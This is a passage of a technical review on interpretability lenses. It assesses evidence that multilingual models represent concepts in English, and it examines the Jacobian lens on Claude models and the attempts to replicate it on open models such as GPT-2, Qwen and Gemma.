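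These results suggest that the unembedding exaggerates the role of English, by an amount that varies between models. But the clouds come from the model's states on ordinary text, so a state may lie in the Spanish cloud because the input is Spanish, whatever the model is computing. Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions and say they can't determine which method best reflects the computation.

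### Interventions across languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a model handles the concept and the output language separately. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate a word such as "book" from German into Italian, and another to translate a word such as "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

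When Dumas and colleagues copied a state from before layer 12, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. When they copied one from layers 12 to 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian, and from later layers, "book" in Italian. At that position, the model therefore represented the output language before the concept. This makes a literal translation from English less likely, since the target language was already represented when English words became the logit lens's top predictions. The order may depend on the task, because they report that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order in factual questions.

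In a second experiment, they replaced the states at the word to be translated with an average over five prompts, in which the same concept appeared in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian respectively. The model translated the concept into Chinese more accurately from this average than from the states of a single prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a confused mixture. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages did not improve accuracy. The improvement from averaging across languages also appeared in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, among others.

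This is good evidence for a shared concept, but that concept might still be English. If the model turned each of the five words into an English representation, their average would also be English and would translate just as well. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* leaves the same question open. It reports that models develop a small core of language-independent parameters, and tests the core's importance by switching it off, but these parameters could serve every language by working on English-like states.

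Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) compared English with other languages more directly in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They found that vectors computed from English text steered a model more effectively than vectors computed in the language of the input and output. This result does not depend on a word list, and it is consistent with a concept space shaped by English. It could also mean that models represent the steered property more clearly in English, the language they handle best, making the English vectors less noisy.

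*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) changed the output language of seven models by steering along directions that separate two languages. Steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it, but the experiments with Chinese and Spanish showed that this kind of asymmetry is not general. The study shows that these directions influence the language a model writes in, but it doesn't establish whether the model needs an English component while it works out a Chinese answer.

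*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the most direct test of whether English words read from a model's activations affect its answer in another language. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "小" ("small"), and it answered "大" ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer became "长" ("long"). On their multilingual prompts, the Jacobian lens also recovered known intermediates much better than the logit lens.

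The swap shows that a direction obtained from English words influences a Chinese answer, but not that the state contained anything specifically English. Consider one pair of words, and let $a$ and $b$ be the state's coordinates along "big" and "long". Exchanging them gives

$$h' = h + (a-b)\,(v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}})$$

Subtracting one vector from the other cancels whatever they have in common, including any component that marks them as English. The swap therefore mainly exchanges one concept for another, and could work even if the state is language-neutral. If translations share a direction, the swap may also add part of "长" to the state directly. Gurnee and colleagues ruled out a similar shortcut by comparing the depths at which swaps took effect, but only for two-step factual questions, not translations.

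A better test would compare this swap with one along the Chinese words' directions, at the same layers. A general difference in length between English and Chinese vectors would not affect the comparison, because making both vectors in a swap longer by the same factor shrinks the coordinates by that factor and leaves $h'$ unchanged. If the English directions worked better, the model's concepts would probably be more closely aligned with English. The review used Chinese tokens for the intermediates as one of its baselines on Qwen 3.6 27B. It counts both the multilingual readouts and the causal effect as replicated.

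The reviewer finds the multilingual results only "mildly interesting" and worries that they could be spurious, but concludes on balance that Claude seems to represent things in English by default. The reviewer guesses that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

The lens also listed "Chinese" on the antonym prompt. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is how the model keeps track of which language to answer in. But in their experiment with Spanish passages, Claude kept writing in Spanish after the swap to "French", so the language name on the list may not determine the output language.

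### Which claims depend on the word lists

The evidence for an English phase comes from word lists. The phase is well established in Llama 2, but weaker or absent in some models with more balanced training. The claim that a model forms an English word and then translates it has no support beyond those lists, and the target language appears early in Llama 2 7B, which is evidence against the claim.

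Interventions support the claim that models share concepts across languages and can combine them with different output languages. They support less strongly the claim that these shared concepts are biased towards English. The evidence for that bias is mainly Schut and colleagues' comparison of steering vectors and the replication in Qwen, with some support from the mixture model's results for Llama 2 and Aya 23. A more direct test would remove the English component from the middle layers and check that the concept remains.

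## The Jacobian lens on Claude models

Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) applies a separate matrix for each layer, but its matrices consist of derivatives instead of trained weights. The derivatives measure how a small change in a middle layer's state would change the states at the end of the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the method in July 2026 and tested it on several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

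### From derivatives to a word list

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the state at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change to one of its entries affects the final state at the same position and, through attention, the final states at later positions. The derivative $\partial h_{\text{final},t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ is a square matrix of the effects on the final state at position $t'$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $j$ of $h_{\text{final},t'}$ changes with entry $i$ of $h_{\ell,t}$.

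The derivative on a single prompt depends heavily on the question in that prompt. Suppose ten prompts each contain a different question about Mars, and one of the questions is about its colour. On every prompt, a small step along the model's "Mars" direction raises the score of "Mars" by 1 and the score of that prompt's answer by 1. On the colour prompt, "Mars" and "red" both gain 1. On average over the ten prompts, "Mars" still gains 1, but "red" gains only 0.1.

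The J-lens uses an average of this kind, over prompts, positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \text{mean}_{x,\;t\le t'}\;D_\ell(x,t,t')$$

where $D_\ell(x,t,t')$ is the matrix of derivatives defined above, for prompt $x$.

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. This gives one matrix per layer, which then serves for every prompt:

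$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell J_\ell]\,W_U$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, $\text{Norm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$. In the last few layers, $J_\ell$ is close to the identity, so the two lenses agree. In earlier layers, a token with unembedding vector $u$ has the direction $J_\ell u$ instead of $u$.

The calculation on Sonnet 4.5 differs slightly from the formula. It takes the derivative of the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noisy words to the lists. The published pseudocode also sums the derivatives over target positions, whereas the formula averages them. If every pair of positions counts equally, summing only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the final norm removes.

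Each prompt requires one backward pass (the procedure that computes derivatives) for every entry of the state, so larger models require more computation. But the method needs few prompts. With ten, the J-lens was already better than the logit lens and the tuned lens at recovering intermediates.

### Recovering known intermediates

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates, using the area under the pass@k curve. The J-lens scored highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and a set of association prompts, but substantial on multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhymes and misspelled words.

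The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts. The researchers read those prompts at a full stop and at a line break, where the next token is a poor indication of what the model is computing. The tuned lens mostly shows the next token, so it is at a particular disadvantage there.

The two-step question with the intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red" helps explain the J-lens's modest lead on factual questions. Until 58% of the way through the model, the logit lens's top tokens are fragments such as "vah" and "valea". After that, it shows "Mars" and then "red". The J-lens shows both words over about the same layers, and its advantage is that it shows "color" earlier. Because pass@k accepts the intermediate at any layer, showing readable words earlier doesn't raise the score.

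When Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, the results of the three steps topped the J-lens's lists in the order of the calculation. The number 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching, which does not use the lens, showed that the intermediate values affected the answer at the same depths.

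The ranking of the lenses reverses when they are scored by how well they agree with the model's next-token prediction, with the J-lens worst through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider this low agreement a merit. That is reasonable, but it means that nobody can validate a J-lens list by comparing it with the model's output. When a prompt's intermediate steps are unknown, the available check is to intervene on the model.

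### Removing and swapping directions

Measured by KL divergence, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate answer in two-step questions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit lens or tuned lens direction. This shows that the J-lens direction matters more to the output, though a large change could also come from damage unrelated to the word.

Gurnee and colleagues took 50 two-step questions and, using the Jacobian lens's directions, swapped each intermediate answer for a random alternative from the same category. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, then gave the final answer implied by the replacement on 54% of questions, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so on 70%. Swaps along the other lenses' directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

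How often swaps succeeded depended strongly on the kind of concept. In another test, the researchers applied the same swap, such as "France" for "China", to prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. They did the same for months, animals and number words, with four questions per category. The expected answer came first in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of the 48 for number words. Across all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

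Swaps failed mostly where the original concept's direction was weak in the state before the swap. For number words, the model may do its calculation elsewhere, or it may represent small numbers along directions that do not match their tokens. The researchers could not tell which. These failures are a reason not to generalize from the arithmetic example, in which the lens displayed every intermediate number in the right order.

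### Why derivatives and regression differ

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the remaining layers with a linear map. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why their results differ. The tuned lens fits its map by regression, so it finds what the final state usually contains when the middle state contains "Mars", including anything later layers compute from it. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of adding slightly more "Mars". Such a small change will rarely trigger a new step of computation, so the J-lens's list mostly omits what later layers would compute.

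Suppose, for example, that one coordinate $x$ of the state is +1 when the model has identified Mars and −1 when it has not, with each case occurring half of the time. The later layers use $x$ unchanged as the score for "Mars". They also set the score for "red" to +1 if $x$ is positive and −1 if it is negative.

A tiny change to $x$ never flips the switch, so the derivative is 1 for "Mars" and 0 for "red". The regression slope is 1 for both, because "red" always accompanies "Mars". A lens built from derivatives would list only "Mars", and one built from regression would rank the two words equally.

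If $x$ instead follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, some states lie close to zero, where a tiny change flips the switch and the derivative is very large. The average derivative for "red" rises to about 0.80, and the regression slope falls to the same value.

This is an instance of a general result, which Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, applied to the J-lens. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and future final states, treated as a function of the middle state alone. In one dimension, with $p$ the density of $h$, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma^2$ its variance, integration by parts gives

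$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh$$

For a Gaussian, $p'(h) = -(h-\mu)\,p(h)/\sigma^2$. Substituting this turns the last expression into $\text{Cov}(f(h),h)/\sigma^2$, the slope of the least-squares line. The version for whole states is

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(h,f(h))$$

where $J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. For any other smooth distribution, Yan and colleagues derive the exact gap between the two:

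$$\text{slope} - \mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}[f(h)])\,r(h)\big], \qquad r(h) = \frac{p'(h)}{p(h)} + \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

The term $r(h)$ is zero everywhere if the states are Gaussian, so the gap depends on how far they depart from a Gaussian and on whether the departures coincide with changes in the output.

In real models, the average derivative and the best linear predictor differ a lot. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the Gaussian argument because a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured the resulting gap in 12-layer models about as large as the smallest GPT-2. For the update that a single layer adds, the two had a cosine of only 0.44, compared with 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance.

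Yan and colleagues estimated the errors over longer distances in Qwen3-8B. Both the non-Gaussian gap and the error of any straight-line approximation shrank as the layer approached the output. Yan and colleagues suggest that the larger errors in early layers explain why the J-lens fails there. Their estimate of the total error is rough because it adds the squared size of the gap between two matrices to a squared prediction error. Adding these is strictly correct only if the states have unit variance in every direction.

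Even if the states were Gaussian, the derivative and the regression slope could differ in a transformer, because the final state also depends on other token positions. The derivative holds those positions fixed, while the regression slope includes their effects to the extent that they correlate with the middle state. Suppose the final value is $h + z$, where $h$ is the middle state's value and $z$ comes from an earlier position and rises by 0.5 on average when $h$ rises by 1. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, but the regression slope is 1.5.

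The tuned lens is also fitted differently from the regression in the theorem. It minimizes KL divergence from the next-token distribution at one position, while the regression is a least-squares fit to the average of present and future states. The theorem therefore does not imply that the J-lens and the tuned lens would give the same lists if states were Gaussian.

### Which directions survive the average

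Ostrow and colleagues describe what the J-lens favours without assuming Gaussian states. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of the average response is a product of three numbers:

$$\|v J_\ell\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the change that a small step along $v$ causes in the final states. The factors $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ measure how consistent that change is across later positions and across contexts, respectively. Both lie between 0 and 1. A document's topic should have a high $\rho_\tau$, while the part of speech of the current word should have a low one because it changes with nearly every token.

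A direction with strong but varying effects can therefore be almost absent from the lens. If a step along it raises "cold" in one context and lowers it in another, the effects cancel. This probably affects directions that trigger a task, such as the antonym vector, because their effect depends on the word they act on.

Derivatives also measure responses to states that the model never produces. The states that occur in practice fill only a small part of the space, and some small changes lead outside that part. A regression uses only real states, so it has no information about those changes.

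In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrealistic states matter to the J-lens. In three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, they split each derivative into a part for changes that stay among realistic states and a part for changes that leave them. They had expected the first part to account for most of the lens's performance, but it did substantially worse than the full lens at recovering intermediates, and much of the useful signal came from the second.

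One reason is that the realistic directions differ from state to state, so their contributions increasingly cancelled out in the average towards the later layers. Mackey and colleagues had to estimate which changes are realistic, so the split is approximate. They think the remaining signal reflects regularities that training imposes on the whole network. That is plausible, but the lens still depends on how the model responds in situations that ordinary text does not test.

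### The contribution of future tokens

Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of future positions. For example, a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". It retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before the words that determine which fact is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there, so the logit lens may rank it low. But strengthening the representation of "basketball" at that position would make the model more likely to output "basketball" after "of", and the J-lens captures this effect because its derivatives include later positions.

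Gurnee and colleagues tested versions of the lens that count only the present position or only later ones. Nanda interprets the results as showing that the present-only versions are only mildly better than the logit lens. The researchers describe performance as fairly consistent across the design choices they tried, but told Nanda that the present-only version is visibly better than the logit lens in earlier layers. As with "Mars", pass@k would not reflect that advantage if the same word also appears in later layers.

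Results on Qwen3-8B suggest a smaller role for future positions. Yan and colleagues counted the combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate was among the top ten tokens. The average count was 18.7 for the full lens, 17.1 for a version with only the present position, and 15.0 for a version without the present position. On two-step questions, dropping the later positions lowered the count more, from 16.6 to 13.3. The count is higher for words that stay in the top ten for many layers, so it isn't directly comparable with pass@k. The experiment did not include the logit lens.

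Because the J-lens includes future positions, it ranks words by how strongly the state would, on average, incline the model to say them now or later. A high rank for "basketball" at the word "Jordan" therefore does not show whether the model will say "basketball" next, twenty tokens later or not at all.

### A small component with a large effect

The J-lens's directions describe only a small part of the state. To measure that part, Gurnee and colleagues approximated vectors as sums of a few J-lens directions with positive weights. They had to limit the number of directions because the vocabulary has more tokens than the state has dimensions, so an unrestricted sum could reproduce nearly any vector.

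The researchers obtained a vector for each concept by asking Claude to "Tell me about" it, recording the model's state just before the answer, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. A sum of 16 J-lens directions accounted for a median of 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. The researchers then asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced either the J-lens component of the item's vector or the remainder with the same part of another item's vector. They counted a swap as successful if the new item reached the model's top five answers.

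The researchers repeated the comparison on 90 two-step questions, where the new answer had to come first. The vector for each intermediate concept came from prompts that implied the concept in different ways, and J-lens directions explained roughly 10–15% of these vectors' variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the words themselves | 88% | 60% |
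| J-lens component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens component held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The naming result partly follows from the method, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The two-step questions are a stronger test, since the intermediate answer never appears in the output. On these questions, changing the remainder had some effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers kept the change from re-entering the J-lens directions in later layers.

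In the naming experiment, the researchers scaled all swaps to the same size. Before scaling, a component with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The 59% result therefore shows that these directions are far more effective for their length, but not that the component would have the same effect without the scaling.

A model's state can vary little along a direction even when later layers respond strongly to it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the average derivative can explain arbitrarily little or much of the variance.

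Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-lens directions as a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a limited store of information that many mental processes can use. The accuracy of the lists doesn't depend on this comparison, but the comparison suggests which information they might omit. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Claude can therefore do a good deal using information that has little connection to the words on the list.

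### What the lists omit or misstate

**A word may stand for something other than itself.** After Claude read the single word "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When Claude read lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few items, including words it had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at a time, even counting words found at any layer. A group of related words may therefore represent one idea, such as "animals".

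Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) think the estimate that about 25 J-lens directions are active at once is too high, because several tokens can describe facets of the same thing. Their commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited.

A word can also appear because the prompt mentions it. When Claude read JavaScript code with an instruction to imagine that it was Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens's list. The model's other representation of the code barely changed, as measured by a separate probe for Python code from which Gurnee and colleagues had removed the J-lens component. Conversely, a past-tense sentence moved a probe for tense by about six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the list.

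**The J-lens shows only single tokens.** A concept such as "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognize that they belong together. On a question whose intermediate was "photosynthesis", the J-lens's best result was "phot". The scores on the six main sets do not reflect this weakness, because all the intermediates in those sets were single tokens.

The researchers also tried a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the states at the end of passages that lead up to it, then adjusted for how the states normally vary. The template lens recovered "photosynthesis" and worked about equally well for intermediates of one to four tokens. Like the tuned lens, though, it relies on what usually accompanies a word rather than on derivatives, and it sometimes showed the answer too early.

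The list also does not show how concepts relate. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader cannot tell whether the model represents a spider with eight legs or three separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well organize its concepts in ways the list leaves out.

In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens's token lists are mostly noise. The directions for different tokens occupy only a small part of the space in these layers, and they are nearly at right angles to the other lenses' directions. The early layers may contain no concepts ready to be put into words, or they may contain some in a form that can't be read using an average derivative.

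One experiment, which measured the model's states without the J-lens, suggests that the boundary is more than an artifact of the lens. The researchers replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors and measured where the resulting state lay between the two unmixed states. In early layers, the state moved gradually as they changed the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped from one country's state to the other's. This shows that the model's processing changes at that depth, but not that earlier layers lack readable concepts.

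Some lists in the middle layers make no sense either. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these come from noise in the average, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognize. They have not measured how common such lists are. Nanda expects many false positives as well as missed concepts, and would like data on how often each occurs.

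## Testing the Jacobian lens on open models

Outside researchers can't run experiments inside Claude, so they have tested the Jacobian lens on models whose weights are public. Their results seem to conflict. On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer. On a Qwen model little more than twice the size of GPT-2 medium, it recovered known intermediates better than the logit lens on all six original prompt sets.

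### The reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

For *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B. They used 25 passages of 128 tokens and left out the first four positions of each, where the states are unusually large. Each passage requires one backward pass for each of the 5,120 entries in a state, or 128,000 passes in total. Using 1,000 passages, as Gurnee and colleagues did on Claude, would have required about 5 million. The team also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using only four passages, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. This lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it closely.

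The team wrote new prompts to suit Qwen's abilities. They compared the J-lens direction for the English intermediate with the logit lens direction for the same word, and with the directions for its Chinese translation and for the final answer. They scored the readouts by the harmonic mean of the intermediate's rank, which depends mostly on the best results, so ranks of 1 and 1,000 average to about 2. They scored the swaps by how much the probability of the newly correct answer rose.

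The results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words matched those on Claude. Scores on the association prompts were poor, but Nanda counts the result as a success. Only one word per passage counted as correct in the new set, and related words ranked much higher than others in the examples the team read. Nanda may be right, but this judgment relies on the team's reading of examples rather than on the scores. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda says may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

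On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediates had some effect, but swapping the final answers worked better throughout, so it is unclear whether Qwen used the intermediates at all. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and their answers too simply related to the intermediates. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "is a capital", then swapping "France" for another country also swaps part of the answer. This explanation would not predict the earlier result on Claude, where swapping the intermediates had worked better than swapping the answers in the middle layers.

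Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the replication also found these tokens in the lens's lists after ambiguous text, for example at the end of a line that might be prose or verse. When the team steered against these tokens' directions, Qwen recognized puns and rhymes less often. Told that a boiled egg every morning is "hard to beat", it normally explained the pun, but with steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. The team used only a few hand-picked prompts, and removing the directions instead of steering against them had little effect. Still, the result suggests that a lens can show more abstract concepts when the vocabulary contains tokens for them.

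### The failed replication on GPT-2

A replication attempt posted online in 2026 tested the J-lens on GPT-2 small and medium. It mainly measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the comparison lens at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, where both lenses had a median rank of 220 or 221. The experimenter first fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences, then on 150, and got essentially the same result.

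These losses are not evidence against the original claim. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that the J-lens agreed worst with Claude's next token. They argued for the method because it recovered intermediates, which the GPT-2 experiment did not test.

The experimenter also measured the probability that each lens gave to the actual tokens one to five places ahead. This test better matches the design of the J-lens, which averages over effects on later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, which means it gave the actual tokens between about 1/3,000 and 1/8,000 of the probability that the logit lens gave them. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was 5.0 nats for the first token, 6.8 for the second and about 7.2 for the other three. Most of the widening occurs between the first token and the second, although the experimenter describes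 the gap as widening with distance.

This is evidence against using the J-lens to forecast the next few words of a text, and weaker evidence against using it to find concepts. Many of the next five tokens in ordinary text are commas or words like "the", so a lens that shows "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" will usually score badly even if the article turns to basketball 20 words later. The measure also penalizes overconfidence heavily, since a lens can rank a token fairly high and still give it almost no probability. In GPT-2 small, the gap was about the same at all five distances, which suggests a general mismatch rather than a problem specific to future tokens. A fairer test would use only content words, look for them anywhere later in the passage, and compare their ranks with their usual ranks on unrelated text.

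### Common tokens and a false win

Both lenses include the offset of GPT-2's final norm, which tends to add more to the scores of common tokens. The experimenter found a correlation of 0.656 between the amount added and the logarithm of the token's frequency. A lens can therefore rank the next token fairly high just because that token is common.

Subtracting the offset made both lenses worse at the first layer. The median rank of the model's next token went from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so the offset does not explain the difference between the two. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a random order would put the median rank near 25,000. Without the offset, the J-lens did worse than chance at the first layer, so its map must have been moving the model's likely next tokens down the list.

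In another test, the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each J-lens matrix and set the rest to zero. The J-lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine tokens came first across the 60 prompts, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. The experimenter traced the remaining entries to two of the outlier dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel had identified in GPT-2. The lens gave much the same list for every prompt, and the list scored well because filler is common.

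Counting the distinct top tokens is an easy way to detect this problem. A stricter control is to score a fixed list of the most common tokens on the same prompts. If a lens does not score higher than that list, its score is weak evidence of what the state contains.

### Dominant coordinates and fitting choices

A separate experiment on GPT-2 medium, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, also found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at matching the next token. It traced the problem to a few directions that the matrix amplified about ten times as much as the rest, which favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix reduced their influence:

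$$J'_\ell = J_\ell + \lambda I$$

The match improved at every layer as $\lambda$ increased. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the lens approaches the logit lens, which was already better on this measure. When $\lambda$ is very large, $J_\ell$ has little effect and the final norm removes the factor $\lambda$. At layer 12, though, the combination scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275. This suggests that the J-lens matrix contained some useful information that the logit lens lacked, although parts of the experiment used samples of only 32.

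Fitting the lens on more text would probably not have fixed the problem. The random error in the matrix fell with the square root of the number of prompts, and using more than about 100 prompts brought little benefit in the experiment. Early layers need more text than late ones. The error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to be equally precise.

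The choice of positions mattered more in the failed replication. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. Models often produce very large vectors at the first positions, which may distort the average. Even with 32 positions left out, the J-lens still lost the comparison at every layer.

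*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four mistakes its developer made while writing the code, each of which still produced plausible numbers. One version used the state entering each layer instead of the state leaving it. Its directions had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of a published lens, a difference small enough to mistake for noise. The corrected code reached 0.998.

A cosine of 0.96 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because each layer adds to the existing state and so much of any J-lens matrix passes that state through unchanged. The directions from an untrained OLMo model had a cosine of 0.509 with those from the trained one, which fell to 0.008 once the developer subtracted this pass-through part. The GPT-2 experimenter checked the derivatives against small changes to the real network and found that they matched almost exactly. This rules out errors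 in calculating the derivatives, but not a poor choice of which derivatives to average.

Dominant coordinates also occur in larger, newer models. In Gemma 4 31B, the final norm's gain shrinks some coordinates about 30 times as much as others. *An exploration of the J-lens* found that leaving out this gain made comparisons between layers' J-lens matrices misleading, because a few coordinates dominated the results. Either including the gain or removing eight coordinates fixed most of the problem. The word lists already include the gain, so this error affects them less than it affects comparisons between layers.

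### Known intermediates in small Qwen and Gemma models

The most complete public test uses Qwen3.5-0.8B. *The Jacobian lens* fitted the matrices on 100 Wikipedia passages in about 11 hours on a laptop, then scored both lenses on the six original sets of prompts. It publishes the prompts, scores and code. The table gives the area under the pass@k curve.

| Prompts | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
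| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Arithmetic | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-step questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Rhymes | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens did much better than the other lens on four sets, and neither recovered much on the remaining two. It succeeded on arithmetic in the smaller model, so Qwen 3.6 27B is less likely to have been too weak for Nanda's arithmetic test. A difference in the prompts or an error seems a better explanation, though Nanda's team also tested swaps, while the work on the smaller model tested only readouts.

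The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens came mostly from the middle layers. At layer 17 of 24, it ranked the intermediate higher in 59.5% of cases, compared with 15.8% in the early layers. The J-lens could also show a relevant concept when the model answered incorrectly. On a French prompt asking for the season after summer, "season" reached second place in the J-lens's list, although the model's most likely next word was "année" ("year") rather than "automne" ("autumn").

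*JLence*, a reimplementation of the Jacobian lens (J-lens) tested on two Qwen 2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models, found that whether the J-lens outperformed the logit lens on the same model depended on the prompt. On ordinary text, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens at predicting the next token in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. But on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between second and fourth at layers 7 to 13 of the same model, while the logit lens ranked it between 173rd and 7,962nd in the middle layers.

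"Paris" is also the next token on that prompt, so the two results differ more in the kind of word than in what they measure. The J-lens appears to be much better at finding content words than at predicting commas and articles. However, the Eiffel Tower prompt is a poor test of two-step reasoning, since a model could associate the tower with Paris without first identifying France. *J-Space* (2026) instead tested Gemma 3 4B with the prompt about the web-spinning animal. "Spiders" topped the J-lens's list at layers 22 to 24, whereas "spider" appeared in the logit lens's list only after layer 26. This is a better example of an intermediate step, but it comes from a single prompt.

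In *JLence*, model size affected next-token agreement. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens's top token matched the model's top token 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. In Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens also agreed with the model more often than the logit lens did at layers 19 to 26, but less often after that. On Claude, however, the J-lens had the lowest agreement through most of the model, so even this measure does not rank the lenses consistently across models.

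### Swaps that change too much

Interventions on the smaller models often worked, but less selectively than on Claude. When *JLence* swapped "France" for "China" in the middle layers, the answers to questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to those for China. As a control, it applied the same swap to a question about Germany's capital, where the answer should have stayed "Berlin". In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" stayed at about 0.005. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and in Gemma 2 9B, the probability of "Beijing" rose to 0.72. The swap in these two models seems to have replaced something like "European country", so the changed answers about France do not show that the direction means "France".

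The result with Spanish passages did not replicate either. After the swap from "Spanish" to "French", the Qwen 2.5 models and Gemma 2 9B switched to French, whereas Claude had kept writing in Spanish.

*JLence* also removed the 40 strongest J-lens directions from Gemma 2 9B and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random ones.

| Decline in performance | J-lens directions removed | Random directions removed |
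|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

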